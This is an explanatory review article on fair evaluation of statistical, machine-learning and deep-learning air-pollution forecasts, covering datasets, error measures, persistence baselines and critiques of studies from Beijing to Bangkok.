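# Comparing statistical, machine-learning and deep-learning forecasts of air pollution on one dataset: fair practice and common failures

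## The forecasting task, the competing models and the basic error measures

Air-pollution forecasting predicts the concentration of a pollutant at a given place over the next hours or days. Authorities use the forecasts to inform the public and to decide on measures such as traffic restrictions. In *Machine learning algorithms to forecast air quality*, Méndez, Merayo and Núñez (2023) surveyed 155 papers from 2011 to 2021. The most common target in those papers was PM2.5, the mass of particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres in a cubic metre of air. More than half of the papers concerned a Chinese city.

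A typical study fits several kinds of forecasting model to one record of a pollutant and reports which had the smallest error. Some researchers conclude from such results that machine learning and deep learning forecast pollution better than older statistical models. Others reply that simple models do as well under fair conditions, and more sceptical researchers argue that a single dataset cannot be used to rank kinds of model at all. Much of the disagreement comes from how studies set up their tests.

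### The records

A monitoring station usually reports one value an hour, which agencies may average into daily values. Values in neighbouring hours are very similar, so an hour ahead it is hard to beat persistence, the forecast that the last observed value will continue. Concentrations also follow a daily cycle, driven by traffic and the mixing of the air, and a yearly cycle, driven by heating and weather. High wind lowers PM2.5, and high humidity usually raises it. Concentrations are unremarkable in most hours but very high in a few, and clean air can turn dirty abruptly. Every long record has gaps because instruments fail.

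Many studies use the same few public files, most of them from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) Machine Learning Repository. Song Chen's *Beijing PM2.5* (2015) has 43,824 rows of hourly readings from the US Embassy in Beijing, with weather data from the city's airport, for 1 January 2010 to 31 December 2014. R Documentation's *PM2.5* lists 2,067 missing PM2.5 values, which is 4.7% of the rows. Chen's *Beijing Multi-Site Air Quality* (2017) has 420,768 rows covering six pollutants and matched weather data at 12 stations from March 2013 to February 2017. Chen's *PM2.5 Data of Five Chinese Cities* (2016) covers Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Chengdu and Shenyang from 2010 to 2015.

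An older file, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Air Quality* (2016), has 9,358 hourly rows from one roadside site in an Italian city, from March 2004 to February 2005. It marks missing values as −200, which a program will treat as a concentration unless they are removed or recoded first.

### Origins, horizons and splits

Every forecast has an origin, the moment at which the forecaster makes it, and a horizon, which is how far ahead it reaches. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write the task as

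$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = g(\mathcal{X}_t, \theta)$$

where $t$ is the origin, $h$ the horizon, $\theta$ the model's fitted parameters and $\mathcal{X}_t$ the information available at time $t$. That information includes the pollutant's own past. It may also include covariates, meaning other inputs such as wind, temperature or a second pollutant. Some covariates have future values that a forecaster can know in advance, such as the hour of the day or a public holiday, and a weather forecast issued before the origin is also fair to use. Tomorrow's measured wind is not. A study that supplies it anyway has carried out a perfect-prognosis evaluation, which poses an easier task than real forecasting.

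To test a model, researchers hold back part of the record. Du, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Air Quality Forecasting Using Hybrid Deep Learning Framework*, divided the Beijing PM2.5 record by date:

| Period | Dates | Hours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 January 2010 to 31 December 2012 | 26,304 | Fit the model's parameters |
| Validation | 1 January to 31 December 2013 | 8,760 | Choose settings, such as the size of a network |
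| Test | 1 January to 31 December 2014 | 8,760 | Measure the error of the finished model |

A chronological split trains the model on the earlier part of the record and tests it on the later part, whereas a random split would scatter the test hours among the training hours.

The researcher must also decide how many origins to use within the test year. With a single series, a fixed origin at the end of 2013 gives only one error for each horizon. Rolling-origin evaluation moves the origin forward and makes a new forecast each time, so moving it daily yields 365 day-ahead forecasts from the test year. At each origin the model receives the newest observations, and the researcher may also refit its parameters. Hewamalage and colleagues note that refitting every time is usual for classical models, whereas machine-learning users mostly retrain only occasionally. When refitting, the researcher can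 let the training period grow (an expanding window) or drop the oldest data to keep its length constant (a rolling window).

### How the models turn past values into a forecast

SARIMA is the seasonal form of ARIMA, the autoregressive integrated moving average model, and the standard classical statistical model in these comparisons. It combines past values, past forecast errors and differencing, which replaces values by their changes in order to remove trends or cycles. A small version for hourly data forecasts the next hour as

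$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = y_{t-23} + \phi\,(y_t - y_{t-24}) + \Theta\, e_{t-23}$$

The model starts with yesterday's value at the hour to be forecast and adds a fraction $\phi$ of the difference between the current value and the value 24 hours before it. The last term, weighted by $\Theta$, corrects for $e_{t-23}$, the model's error for the same hour yesterday. Fitting sets $\phi$ and $\Theta$, which then do not change with the weather. Covariates can be added as further linear terms.

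Boosted trees have no built-in way to represent time, so the modeller first turns the record into a table. Each row pairs the value at one hour with the values at chosen lags (an hour earlier, two hours earlier, a day earlier) and with any covariates. A decision tree splits these rows repeatedly, for instance by whether the last PM2.5 value exceeded 80 and then by whether the wind was weak, and predicts the average outcome of the rows in each final group. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their predictions to make the forecast. The modeller doesn't have to specify thresholds or interactions. Because the predictions come from averages of training rows, the model has little ability to forecast a peak higher than any in the training period. Forecasting the change from the last value instead of the level helps, and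 Hewamalage and colleagues point out that this kind of differencing can be used with any machine-learning method, not just with ARIMA.

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a neural network that processes the input window one hour at a time. It carries a vector of numbers, the cell state $s_t$, from each hour to the next:

$$s_t = f_t \circ s_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{s}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(s_t)$$

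The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ hold numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current inputs and the previous output $h_{t-1}$. The forget gate sets how much of each old entry the network keeps, from almost none near 0 to almost all near 1. The input gate sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{s}_t$ the network adds. After the last hour of the window, a final layer converts $h_t$ into the forecast. The modeller has to choose the window length. Du and colleagues varied it for their network, DAQFF, which puts convolution layers (filters that pick out short local patterns) before an LSTM. This LSTM runs over the window in both directions. DAQFF's one-hour error was lowest with about nine hours of input.

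A transformer does without the hour-by-hour pass and takes a weighted average over the whole window. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, give a simplified version with a single "attention head", which in the notation used above reads

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = D\sum_{i=0}^{L-1} a_i\, v(y_{t-i}), \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=0}^{L-1} \exp(q^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

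Here $L$ is the length of the window, $q$ is a vector computed from the latest hour, $k_i$ is a vector computed from the hour $i$ steps earlier, and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The better $q$ and $k_i$ match, the larger the weight $a_i$. The function $v$ and the matrix $D$ are learned in training. A SARIMA model applies the same coefficients to every window, but these weights change with the data, so the same lag can have different weights in a smoggy week and a clear week. A full transformer stacks many such heads and adds information about the order of the hours, which attention alone mostly lacks.

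A transformer computes a weight for each pair of inputs, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of inputs. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022) introduced PatchTST, a transformer that reduces this number by grouping consecutive values into patches and treating each patch as one input. Grouping two weeks of hourly data into day-long patches cuts the inputs from 336 to 14 and the pairwise weights from 112,896 to 196. PatchTST forecasts each variable only from that variable's own history, so it doesn't use wind readings to forecast PM2.5.

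Pretrained forecasting models are mostly transformers too, but they are trained differently. Developers fit the parameters once, on a large collection of other series, and users then apply the model to a new record without fitting anything, which is called zero-shot forecasting. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model with 120 million parameters. The model rescales each series by its own past statistics, cuts it into patches, and alternates attention across time with attention across related series, such as PM2.5, wind and temperature at the same hour. It takes known future values, such as a weather forecast, alongside the history, and a mask marks unknown values. The output is a set of quantiles, levels below which the true value should fall with a stated probability.

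Chronos-2 can use relations between series that it never trained on because its training data included artificial series that the developers had linked in random ways, some instantly and some with a delay. It accepts at most 8,192 past steps, which is about 341 days of hourly data, slightly less than one yearly cycle. How much covariates help depends on whether their future values are known. *$t_0$* (2026), on a competing pretrained model, reports that covariates raised skill by 6.3 points on benchmark tasks where future values are known and by 2.7 points on tasks where only past values are.

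Environmental agencies also run physical chemistry-transport models, which simulate emissions, winds and chemical reactions, but these comparisons usually omit them.

### One step ahead and many steps ahead

A one-step forecast covers only the next value, which for hourly data is too late for most warnings. Forecasters generally want to predict a whole day or more from one origin. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues, 2011) describes the main ways to produce such forecasts.

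The recursive strategy trains one model for the next value and applies it repeatedly, with each forecast serving as an input to the next. With six lags, the second step is

$$\hat{y}_{t+2} = f(\hat{y}_{t+1}, y_t, \ldots, y_{t-4})$$

From the seventh step on, every input is a forecast, and errors in early forecasts carry into later ones. SARIMA produces its longer forecasts this way. A recursive model with weather inputs also needs weather values for each hour it steps through.

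The direct strategy trains a separate model for each horizon, so that the second step is

$$\hat{y}_{t+2} = f_2(y_t, y_{t-1}, \ldots, y_{t-5})$$

When a separate model forecasts each hour ahead, no model uses another's forecast as an input, so errors do not accumulate. However, forecasting a day of hourly values requires 24 models instead of one. Because the models work independently, their forecasts may form a jagged line where the real series would be smooth.

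A multiple-output model, such as Chronos-2, forecasts the whole horizon at once. This keeps the forecasts for neighbouring hours consistent but uses the same model structure for all of them. Intermediate schemes forecast in blocks. In the terms of *Stratify* (2024), a 24-hour forecast in six-hour blocks uses either four direct models or one model run recursively four times.

Ben Taieb and colleagues found that earlier studies contradicted each other about which strategy was best. In their test on 111 series from a forecasting competition, multiple-output strategies did best. They used only one learning algorithm, so the result may not hold for boosted trees or current networks on pollution data. But it shows that the strategy can change the accuracy of the same algorithm, so a comparison that doesn't report the strategy is hard to interpret.

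Which model is more accurate can also depend on the forecast horizon. Du and colleagues compared an LSTM with linear support vector regression, a method that fits a linear function and ignores errors within a set tolerance. On the Beijing record, the LSTM was far better one hour ahead, with a root mean squared error of 13.03 µg/m³ against 30.60. In a separate experiment with 24-hour forecasts, the linear method had the lower error over the first three hours (38.69 against 45.88), and the LSTM had the lower error from the fourth hour on (57.51 against 60.96 for hours four to six). The LSTM's error rose from 13 to 46 partly because the second experiment required it to produce 24 values from a single hour of input, whereas the first required only one value.

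### The error measures

Suppose a station's last reading is 40 µg/m³ and the next five hourly readings are 44, 52, 60, 54 and 50. The table compares one-step persistence with an invented model. Each error is the observed value minus the forecast.

| Hour | Observed | Persistence | Error | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 40 | 4 | 42 | 2 |
| 2 | 52 | 44 | 8 | 46 | 6 |
| 3 | 60 | 52 | 8 | 54 | 6 |
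| 4 | 54 | 60 | −6 | 58 | −4 |
| 5 | 50 | 54 | −4 | 52 | −2 |

The mean absolute error and the root mean squared error are both in the pollutant's own units:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-\hat{y}_t|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}$$

The model's absolute errors add up to 20, so its MAE is 20/5 = 4.0 µg/m³, against 30/5 = 6.0 µg/m³ for persistence. RMSE gives large errors more weight because it squares them. The model's squared errors add up to 96, so its RMSE is √(96/5) = 4.38 µg/m³, against √(196/5) = 6.26 µg/m³ for persistence.

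R² compares the squared errors with the spread of the test values around their own mean $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_{t}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_{t}(y_t-\bar{y})^2}$$

The five observed values have a mean of 52, and their squared distances from it add up to 136. The model therefore scores 1 − 96/136 = 0.29 and persistence scores 1 − 196/136 = −0.44. Forecasting 52 for every hour would score zero, but nobody could have used this mean at the forecast origin because the test values were still unknown.

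Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, so that errors on different series could be compared. It divides the MAE by the average one-step error of persistence in the training period, which has $T$ values:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}$$

If that training error was 5.0, the model's MASE is 4.0/5.0 = 0.8. Persistence scores 6.0/5.0 = 1.2 because these five hours were more changeable than the training period. Day-ahead forecasts often score well above 1 because the divisor comes from the easier task of forecasting one hour ahead. Computing the divisor at the same horizon as the forecasts fixes this, but Hewamalage and colleagues warn that it complicates both the calculation and its interpretation.

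The skill score compares a model with a reference forecast over the same test hours. With $E$ for whichever error measure the study uses,

$$\text{Skill} = 1-\frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{reference}}}$$

Against persistence, the model's skill is 1 − 4.0/6.0 = 0.33 by MAE and 1 − 4.38/6.26 = 0.30 by RMSE. Positive skill means that the model has a lower error than the reference forecast, and the value depends heavily on which reference is used. Ansari and colleagues measure skill against the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one cycle earlier, such as the same hour yesterday. For a pollutant one hour ahead, that forecast is usually much less accurate than persistence, so the same model would have a higher skill against it.

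## The case that machine learning and deep learning forecast pollutants better

Supporters of learned models, such as boosted trees, LSTMs and transformers, argue that these models suit the way pollution behaves. Du and colleagues point to abrupt switches between clean and dirty air, and to weather influences that depend on one another. For example, if a source emits steadily into a ventilated box, the concentration is inversely proportional to the wind speed. A rise in wind from 1 to 2 metres per second halves the concentration, while a rise from 7 to 8 lowers it by only an eighth. A linear wind term subtracts the same number of micrograms in both cases. A modeller who knows the relation can build it in by hand, for instance by taking logarithms. But the effect of wind may also depend on humidity, season and the direction of the nearest motorway, and nobody can write down all such combinations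 in advance. Trees and networks can learn them from the data, given enough of it.

Supporters also argue that learned models can use many inputs at once, such as several pollutants, the weather and readings from neighbouring stations. *Air Pollution Forecasting in Bucharest* (Serban, Smădu and Cercel, 2025) describes an earlier experiment near Kraków that gave neural networks different sets of inputs for six-hour forecasts of PM2.5. Networks given weather forecasts did best, and an LSTM given only past PM2.5 did worst, especially at the longer horizons. Every model in that experiment was a network, so the result is stronger evidence for using weather data than for using networks. A classical model can also take weather inputs, though only in a form that the modeller specifies.

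The newest argument is that a model pretrained on many kinds of time series may need little local data, because daily cycles, sudden rises and slow declines occur in many of them. Bharadwaj, Gupta and Arjunan (2026), in *Air Quality Arena*, note that this would help most at newly installed stations, which have no long record to train on. Agencies would also not have to retrain a model for every site and pollutant.

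### Early results from Beijing

In a 2018 study typical of the early evidence, Du and colleagues compared their network, DAQFF, with ARIMA, support vector regression and four simpler networks at forecasting next-hour PM2.5 at the US Embassy in Beijing. DAQFF had an RMSE of 8.20 µg/m³, against 10.61 for the best of the simpler networks and 24.52 for ARIMA. Support vector regression did worse than ARIMA. On a second Beijing dataset, with a year of data from 36 stations, DAQFF again had the lowest RMSE, 11.81 µg/m³ against 27.92 for ARIMA.

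The gaps were much smaller when forecasting further ahead. In the last twelve hours of a 24-hour forecast, DAQFF's RMSE was 77.38, about 10% below the 85.60 of linear support vector regression. Du and colleagues left ARIMA out of these longer tests.

The next-hour result is also open to some doubt. On the second record, the LSTM had a lower RMSE than ARIMA (24.96 against 27.92) but a much higher MAE (22.31 against 14.35). The LSTM's RMSE was close to its MAE, so its errors were of similar size in most hours, which suggests a systematic offset. ARIMA's forecasts were apparently close most of the time and occasionally far off.

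The networks received only one hour of input by default, so long memory, the usual reason for choosing an LSTM, cannot explain a lead obtained with that setting. A plain recurrent network without the LSTM's gates also did better than the LSTM on both records. The lead over ARIMA could come from the weather inputs, the nonlinear fit or a badly fitted ARIMA, and the study doesn't separate these. It also doesn't report a score for persistence, so a reader cannot tell whether 24.52 is any better than the score from repeating the last reading.

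### Comparisons in Bucharest and Dallas

Serban and colleagues tested more than thirty models on data from one station in Bucharest, near Lacul Morii lake. The hourly record runs from August 2019 to July 2023 and has 36,060 rows. That is about a thousand more rows than there are hours in the period, so either the file contains surplus rows or the count is wrong. The inputs were past PM2.5, five other pollutants, temperature, wind speed and direction, and calendar variables such as weekday and season. The researchers trained the models on the first 80% of the rows and tested them on the rest, which covered a little under ten months.

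Before splitting the record, Serban and colleagues removed 1,795 values as outliers, filled the gaps by interpolation and set negative readings to zero. Their outlier rule compares each value with moving averages that run both forwards and backwards in time. This rule can delete faulty readings and also real spikes, which are the hardest values to forecast.

The table gives the RMSE in µg/m³ for a selection of the models.

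| Model | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 6.55 | 7.53 | 9.03 |
| SARIMAX (SARIMA with covariates) | 5.68 | 6.55 | 8.73 |
| Support vector regression | 5.82 | 6.88 | 8.57 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 5.26 | 6.51 | 8.20 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 5.21 | 6.45 | 8.06 |
| Convolutional network | 6.57 | 7.31 | 8.57 |
| LSTM | 5.21 | 6.04 | 8.05 |
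| LSTM encoder-decoder | 4.50 | 6.02 | 8.00 |
| Three-layer bidirectional GRU | 4.67 | 5.95 | 7.57 |

The encoder-decoder uses one LSTM to summarise the past 24 hours and another to generate the forecast. The GRU is a simplified LSTM with fewer gates. Serban and colleagues also trained three transformers on windows of the past 48 hours. They conclude that the transformers did best overall, most clearly at longer horizons, and that the better recurrent networks remained competitive one hour ahead.

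Supporters of learned models would expect this order, with linear models at the bottom, tree ensembles in the middle, and recurrent networks and transformers at the top. XGBoost's RMSE was about 8% below SARIMAX's at both one and four hours. The best of eleven recurrent networks was 21% below SARIMAX at one hour and 13% below at four. Picking the best networks by their test errors somewhat overstates their advantage over a single SARIMAX model.

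Not every deep network forecast well, however. The convolutional network did no better than linear regression one hour ahead, and at four hours XGBoost matched the basic LSTM. Serban and colleagues also fine-tuned four versions of T5, a language model, on readings written out as text, and these did poorly. The study reports neither persistence nor the seasonal naive forecast, although persistence is the obvious baseline at horizons of one to four hours.

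A comparison from Dallas County, Texas, gives the view much weaker support. Masud, Unnam and Ali (2026), in *Benchmarking Scientific Machine Learning Models for Air Quality Data*, used daily averages over three stations from 2022 to 2024, with about 1,090 days each for PM2.5 and ozone. They forecast the US air quality index, which converts a concentration into a health scale by a fixed formula, so the errors below are MAEs in index points. The multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network that passes its inputs through a few layers and has no built-in way to represent time.

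| Model | PM2.5, 1 day | PM2.5, 7 days | Ozone, 1 day | Ozone, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 8.28 | 10.20 | 12.82 | 17.17 |
| SARIMAX | 9.89 | 31.71 | 15.60 | 17.00 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 8.21 | 10.23 | 12.88 | 17.48 |
| LSTM | 8.18 | 10.07 | 12.76 | 16.76 |

Masud and colleagues conclude that deep learning outperformed the simpler baselines. One day ahead on PM2.5, the LSTM beat linear regression by 0.10 index points, or 1.3%, over about 220 test days. The perceptron did slightly worse than linear regression on ozone at the same horizon. From a week ahead, none of the models was much use for forecasting PM2.5. The LSTM's squared error was between 99.6% and 100% of the variance of the test values, so it did about as well as a constant forecast of their mean. Masud and colleagues also penalised the networks for departing from the official index formula, which at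 best reduced the LSTM's one-day error on PM2.5 from 8.18 to 8.16.

SARIMAX's far worse results probably come from a fault in the fitting or the evaluation, so they are no basis for ranking classical models below networks. Its error on PM2.5 was 31.71 index points at seven days and 48.41 at fourteen, then fell to 12.48 at thirty. The index has a standard deviation of only 15. Masud and colleagues also report a normalised squared error of 0.9994 for SARIMAX at seven days, almost the same as for linear regression, although its RMSE was more than two and a half times as large. Their own formula gives a value of about 6.6.

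The Dallas design also gave the learned models little information. Both networks and the linear regression received the day's concentration and the day's index, but no weather data. The LSTM processed a sequence of length one, so it could not use earlier days. A nonlinear model can gain little when one of its two inputs is a fixed function of the other at each station. The near-tie is therefore expected, and it provides little evidence about how the same models would compare if given wind, temperature and a longer history.

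### Air Quality Arena

Bharadwaj and colleagues released a much larger comparison in July 2026. They collected hourly readings from official monitoring networks in the United States, India, China, the United Kingdom, Mexico, France and Germany, from July 2022 to June 2025. The readings covered PM2.5, PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres), nitrogen dioxide, sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and ozone. For each pollutant, they kept only stations with at least 70% valid hours and no gap longer than two weeks. That left 14,139 series, each covering one pollutant at one station. China accounted for nearly 8,900 of them, so they sampled 200 Chinese stations per pollutant for the test.

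Each model receives the last 168 hours (one week) of one series and forecasts the next 24 hours. The forecast origin then moves forward by a day. The test period is the last two years, which gives roughly 730 forecasts per series.

Eleven pretrained models made these forecasts zero-shot. Bharadwaj and colleagues set them against six baselines:

- the seasonal naive forecast, with a daily cycle
- AutoETS, which automatically selects a form of exponential smoothing, a classical method that gives recent values the most weight
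- LightGBM, a version of boosted trees, with past values and calendar features as inputs
- DLinear, a simple linear model that they class with the deep-learning baselines
- DeepAR, a recurrent network that forecasts a probability distribution
- PatchTST, a transformer

The last four trained on the first year of data, with a separate model for each pollutant in each network. AutoETS re-estimated its parameters from each 168-hour window.

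The main score is a variant of MASE that divides by the error of the seasonal naive forecast within the 168-hour window. Bharadwaj and colleagues averaged the results over forecasts, stations, pollutants and networks, and divided by the seasonal naive forecast's score. A value of 0.78 therefore means that the scaled error is 22% lower than it would be from repeating yesterday's values.

| Model | Type | All pollutants | PM2.5 |
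|---|---|---|---|
| VisionTS++ | Pretrained | 0.7785 | 0.7536 |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 0.7825 | 0.7589 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 0.7831 | 0.7574 |
| Moirai-2 | Pretrained | 0.7916 | 0.7643 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 0.7929 | 0.7708 |
| Chronos-Bolt | Pretrained | 0.7976 | 0.7801 |
| Sundial | Pretrained | 0.7977 | 0.7770 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | Pretrained | 0.8013 | 0.7729 |
| Moirai-1 | Pretrained | 0.8103 | 0.7785 |
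| TimesFM-1.0 | Pretrained | 0.8298 | 0.7935 |
| PatchTST | Trained locally | 0.8300 | 0.7825 |
| AutoETS | Classical | 0.8949 | 0.8566 |
| DLinear | Trained locally | 0.8999 | 0.7881 |
| DeepAR | Trained locally | 0.9091 | 0.8071 |
| LightGBM | Trained locally | 0.9268 | 0.8470 |
| Seasonal naive | Reference | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Kairos | Pretrained | 1.0121 | 0.9045 |

Ten of the eleven pretrained models scored better than every baseline. VisionTS++, which draws the series as an image and applies a model pretrained on pictures, came first overall and in each of the seven countries. This strongly supports the claim that patterns carry over from other series. PatchTST was trained on a year of readings from the same network, while VisionTS++ was given only one week of readings as input. An agency could start using such a model a week after switching on a new station.

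The advantage of pretraining over a well-trained local model is small, though. On PM2.5 at the US stations, where the average concentration is 7.7 µg/m³, the MAE was 4.05 for seasonal naive, 3.43 for AutoETS, 2.96 for the local model PatchTST and 2.92 for the pretrained VisionTS++. In the overall scores, PatchTST nearly ties with TimesFM-1.0. It also beats seven of the eleven pretrained models on the continuous ranked probability score, the benchmark's second measure, which assesses the whole predicted distribution.

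Pretraining does not ensure a usable forecast either. The pretrained model Kairos did worse overall than repeating yesterday's values. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that its design suits inputs much longer than a week.

On PM2.5, DLinear, a linear model trained on a year of data, scored 0.7881, about two-thirds of the way from AutoETS to VisionTS++. Much of the gain over AutoETS on this pollutant therefore did not require a nonlinear model. The gain may come more from the amount of data, since AutoETS had only seven daily cycles to estimate its parameters from.

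DLinear and LightGBM rank low overall partly because sulphur dioxide is nearly constant at some stations. The MASE divisor at those stations is close to zero, so small errors produce very large scores. On German sulphur dioxide, LightGBM's MASE was about three times that of seasonal naive, yet its MAE in µg/m³ was 29% lower. Bharadwaj and colleagues excluded the most extreme stations, but the remaining ones still inflate the averages. LightGBM's rank below AutoETS is therefore weak evidence against boosted trees, and LightGBM scored slightly better than AutoETS on PM2.5.

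No model in the benchmark received weather data or any other covariate, so the results cannot show whether learned models make better use of wind and humidity, where supporters expect the largest advantage. The results may also understate what some pretrained models can do. Chronos-2, for example, had no weather forecast and only a week of history.

The leaderboard doesn't include last-value persistence, which is usually the harder reference to beat in the first few hours. Its scores are averages over all 24 hours, so readers can't tell whether the pretrained models would beat persistence early in the day-ahead window or only later.

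Some of the target values may not be real measurements. Bharadwaj and colleagues filled the remaining gaps by splitting each series into a trend, repeating cycles and a remainder, interpolating across each gap with the cycles removed, and then restoring the cycles. Their rules allowed up to 30% of a station's hours to be missing. They do not say whether they excluded the filled hours from scoring. Filled stretches are smoother and more regular than real pollution, so including them would make the task easier. Filling from both sides of a gap can also pass later information into a model's input.

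A pretrained model's original training data might also include the test data. Bharadwaj and colleagues inspected the pretrained models' published training collections and found overlap at a small subset of the Chinese stations and at stations in London. The overlapping stations' data covered different dates from those in the benchmark, and they judged the effect negligible. Their check cannot rule out overlap with undisclosed training data.

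## The case that simple models do as well under fair conditions

The Beijing and Bucharest studies reported no score for persistence. Defenders of simple models consider this a serious gap because they think the last reading already contains most of the predictable information about pollution an hour later, which leaves a complex model little to add. When a study still reports a large gain, they suspect that the researchers ran the simple model badly or left out the one that would have been hard to beat.

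Hewamalage and colleagues describe the extreme case, a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus noise with a mean of zero. Persistence is then the best possible forecast, so any model that beats it in a test does so by chance. Pollution is not a random walk, since high concentrations eventually fall back towards the average. But on series that come close to one, such as wind speed, good models also mostly follow the last value, and they often improve on persistence only slightly. Hewamalage and colleagues also warn against judging forecasts by plots, because one-step persistence is the observed line shifted by one step, and on a long graph the two lines look almost the same.

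### How much persistence leaves to gain

A simple artificial series shows how small the possible gain can be. In a first-order autoregressive series, each value depends on the one before it:

$$y_{t+1}-\mu = r\,(y_t-\mu)+\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the long-run mean, $r$ is the correlation between neighbouring values, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that nobody can predict from the past. If the series has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error of persistence is

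$$\text{MSE}_{\text{persistence}} = \sigma^2+\sigma^2-2r\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

Dividing by $\sigma^2$ and subtracting from one gives persistence an R² of $2r-1$.

The best possible forecast moves the last value part of the way back to the mean, to $\mu + r(y_t-\mu)$. Its only error is the noise, which has variance $\sigma^2(1-r^2)$, so its R² is $r^2$. The ratio of the two RMSEs is

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{best}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{persistence}}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{2(1-r)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

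If consecutive hourly readings have a correlation of 0.95, persistence (repeating the last reading) has an R² of 0.900 and the best forecast has an R² of 0.9025. With a standard deviation of 20 µg/m³, the best forecast reduces the RMSE from 6.32 to 6.24 µg/m³, a gain of 1.3%. If a paper reports an R² of 0.90 for next-hour forecasts of such a series, its model therefore does no better than persistence.

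For a forecast $h$ hours ahead, $r^h$ replaces $r$. The table continues the example and adds a second reference forecast, which is always the long-run mean. The gains are reductions in RMSE.

| Hours ahead | R² of persistence | R² of best forecast | Gain over persistence | Gain over the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.903 | 1.3% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 7% | 32% |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 12% | 16% |
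| 24 | −0.42 | 0.09 | 20% | 4% |

At 14 hours ahead and beyond, persistence does worse than the mean. A day ahead, a model can beat persistence by 20% while explaining only 9% of the variance, so a good skill score against persistence at that horizon is mostly due to persistence being a poor reference. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, notes that skill scores usually use either persistence or climatology, the long-run average, as the naive forecast. The best forecast in this example is a linear combination of the two, with weight $r^h$ on the last value.

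The derivation uses an artificial series with no daily cycle, whereas real concentrations may resemble yesterday's at the same hour. It also assumes that values return to the mean at a constant rate, but real pollution clears faster in strong wind, and a nonlinear model could learn that. The largest omission is covariates such as weather forecasts, which could predict some of the noise that past concentrations cannot. If a weather forecast explained a fifth of the noise variance, the RMSE would fall by a further 11%, compared with the 1.3% available from the last value alone. The argument is therefore strong against models that use only the pollutant's own recent past, but much weaker against models with good weather inputs.

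In the Beijing comparison, the DAQFF network had a next-hour RMSE of 8.20 µg/m³, against 24.52 for ARIMA, so its mean squared error was 89% lower. If ARIMA was close to the best linear forecast, most of that gain came from using earlier weather readings, which is hard to believe. It is more likely that ARIMA was badly fitted or the test was faulty.

### A next-hour comparison in Bangkok

Whasphuttisit and Jitsakul did include persistence in *Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Concentration Prediction in an Urban Area of Thailand* (*International Journal of Technology*, 2026). They used 24,840 hourly readings from one Bangkok station, from November 2022 to August 2025. They trained on the first 70%, validated on the next 15% and tested on the last 15%, which ran from March to August 2025.

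Twelve neural networks received the same input, the past 24 hours of PM2.5 and five weather variables, and the same training budget. The researchers averaged five runs of each. The tree models received 43 inputs, including 24 lags, rolling averages, calendar terms and weather. ARIMA and SARIMA used only past PM2.5. Their coefficients stayed fixed, but both models received each new reading before making the next forecast. The table shows the RMSE for some of the models.

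| Model | RMSE (µg/m³) | Gain over persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional plain recurrent network | 5.712 | 8.7% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 5.740 | 8.3% |
| Random forest | 5.825 | 6.9% |
| XGBoost | 5.848 | 6.6% |
| LSTM | 5.873 | 6.2% |
| SARIMA | 5.982 | 4.4% |
| ARIMA | 6.176 | 1.3% |
| Persistence | 6.258 | 0 |
| PatchTST | 7.129 | −13.9% |
| Transformer | 7.637 | −22.0% |
| Same hour yesterday | 9.950 | −59.0% |

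The study's abstract reports that all models improved on persistence by about 5 to 9%. That is roughly true of the trees and recurrent networks, but ARIMA and SARIMA improved less, and both transformers did worse than persistence.

These numbers fit the derivation. Persistence had an R² of 0.587, which implies a correlation of about 0.79 between neighbouring hours. The formula then gives a possible gain of 5.3% from the last value alone, so more than half of the best network's 8.7% gain was possible without weather data or a network. The best network's RMSE was 4.5% below SARIMA's, so its squared error was about 9% lower, compared with the 89% reduction implied in Beijing. Whasphuttisit and Jitsakul also found that the last PM2.5 value had 21 times as much influence on the random forest's forecasts as the next most important input.

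The study also contains an example of a badly run baseline. Whasphuttisit and Jitsakul had earlier concluded that statistical models were unsuitable for hourly PM2.5 in cities. They withdrew that conclusion after finding that they had made ARIMA and SARIMA forecast many steps ahead without new readings, while the networks forecast one hour at a time. The Prophet baseline may still be badly run. Prophet, which adds a trend to repeating cycles and does not use the latest readings, had an RMSE of 49.7 µg/m³, about five times the standard deviation of the test values.

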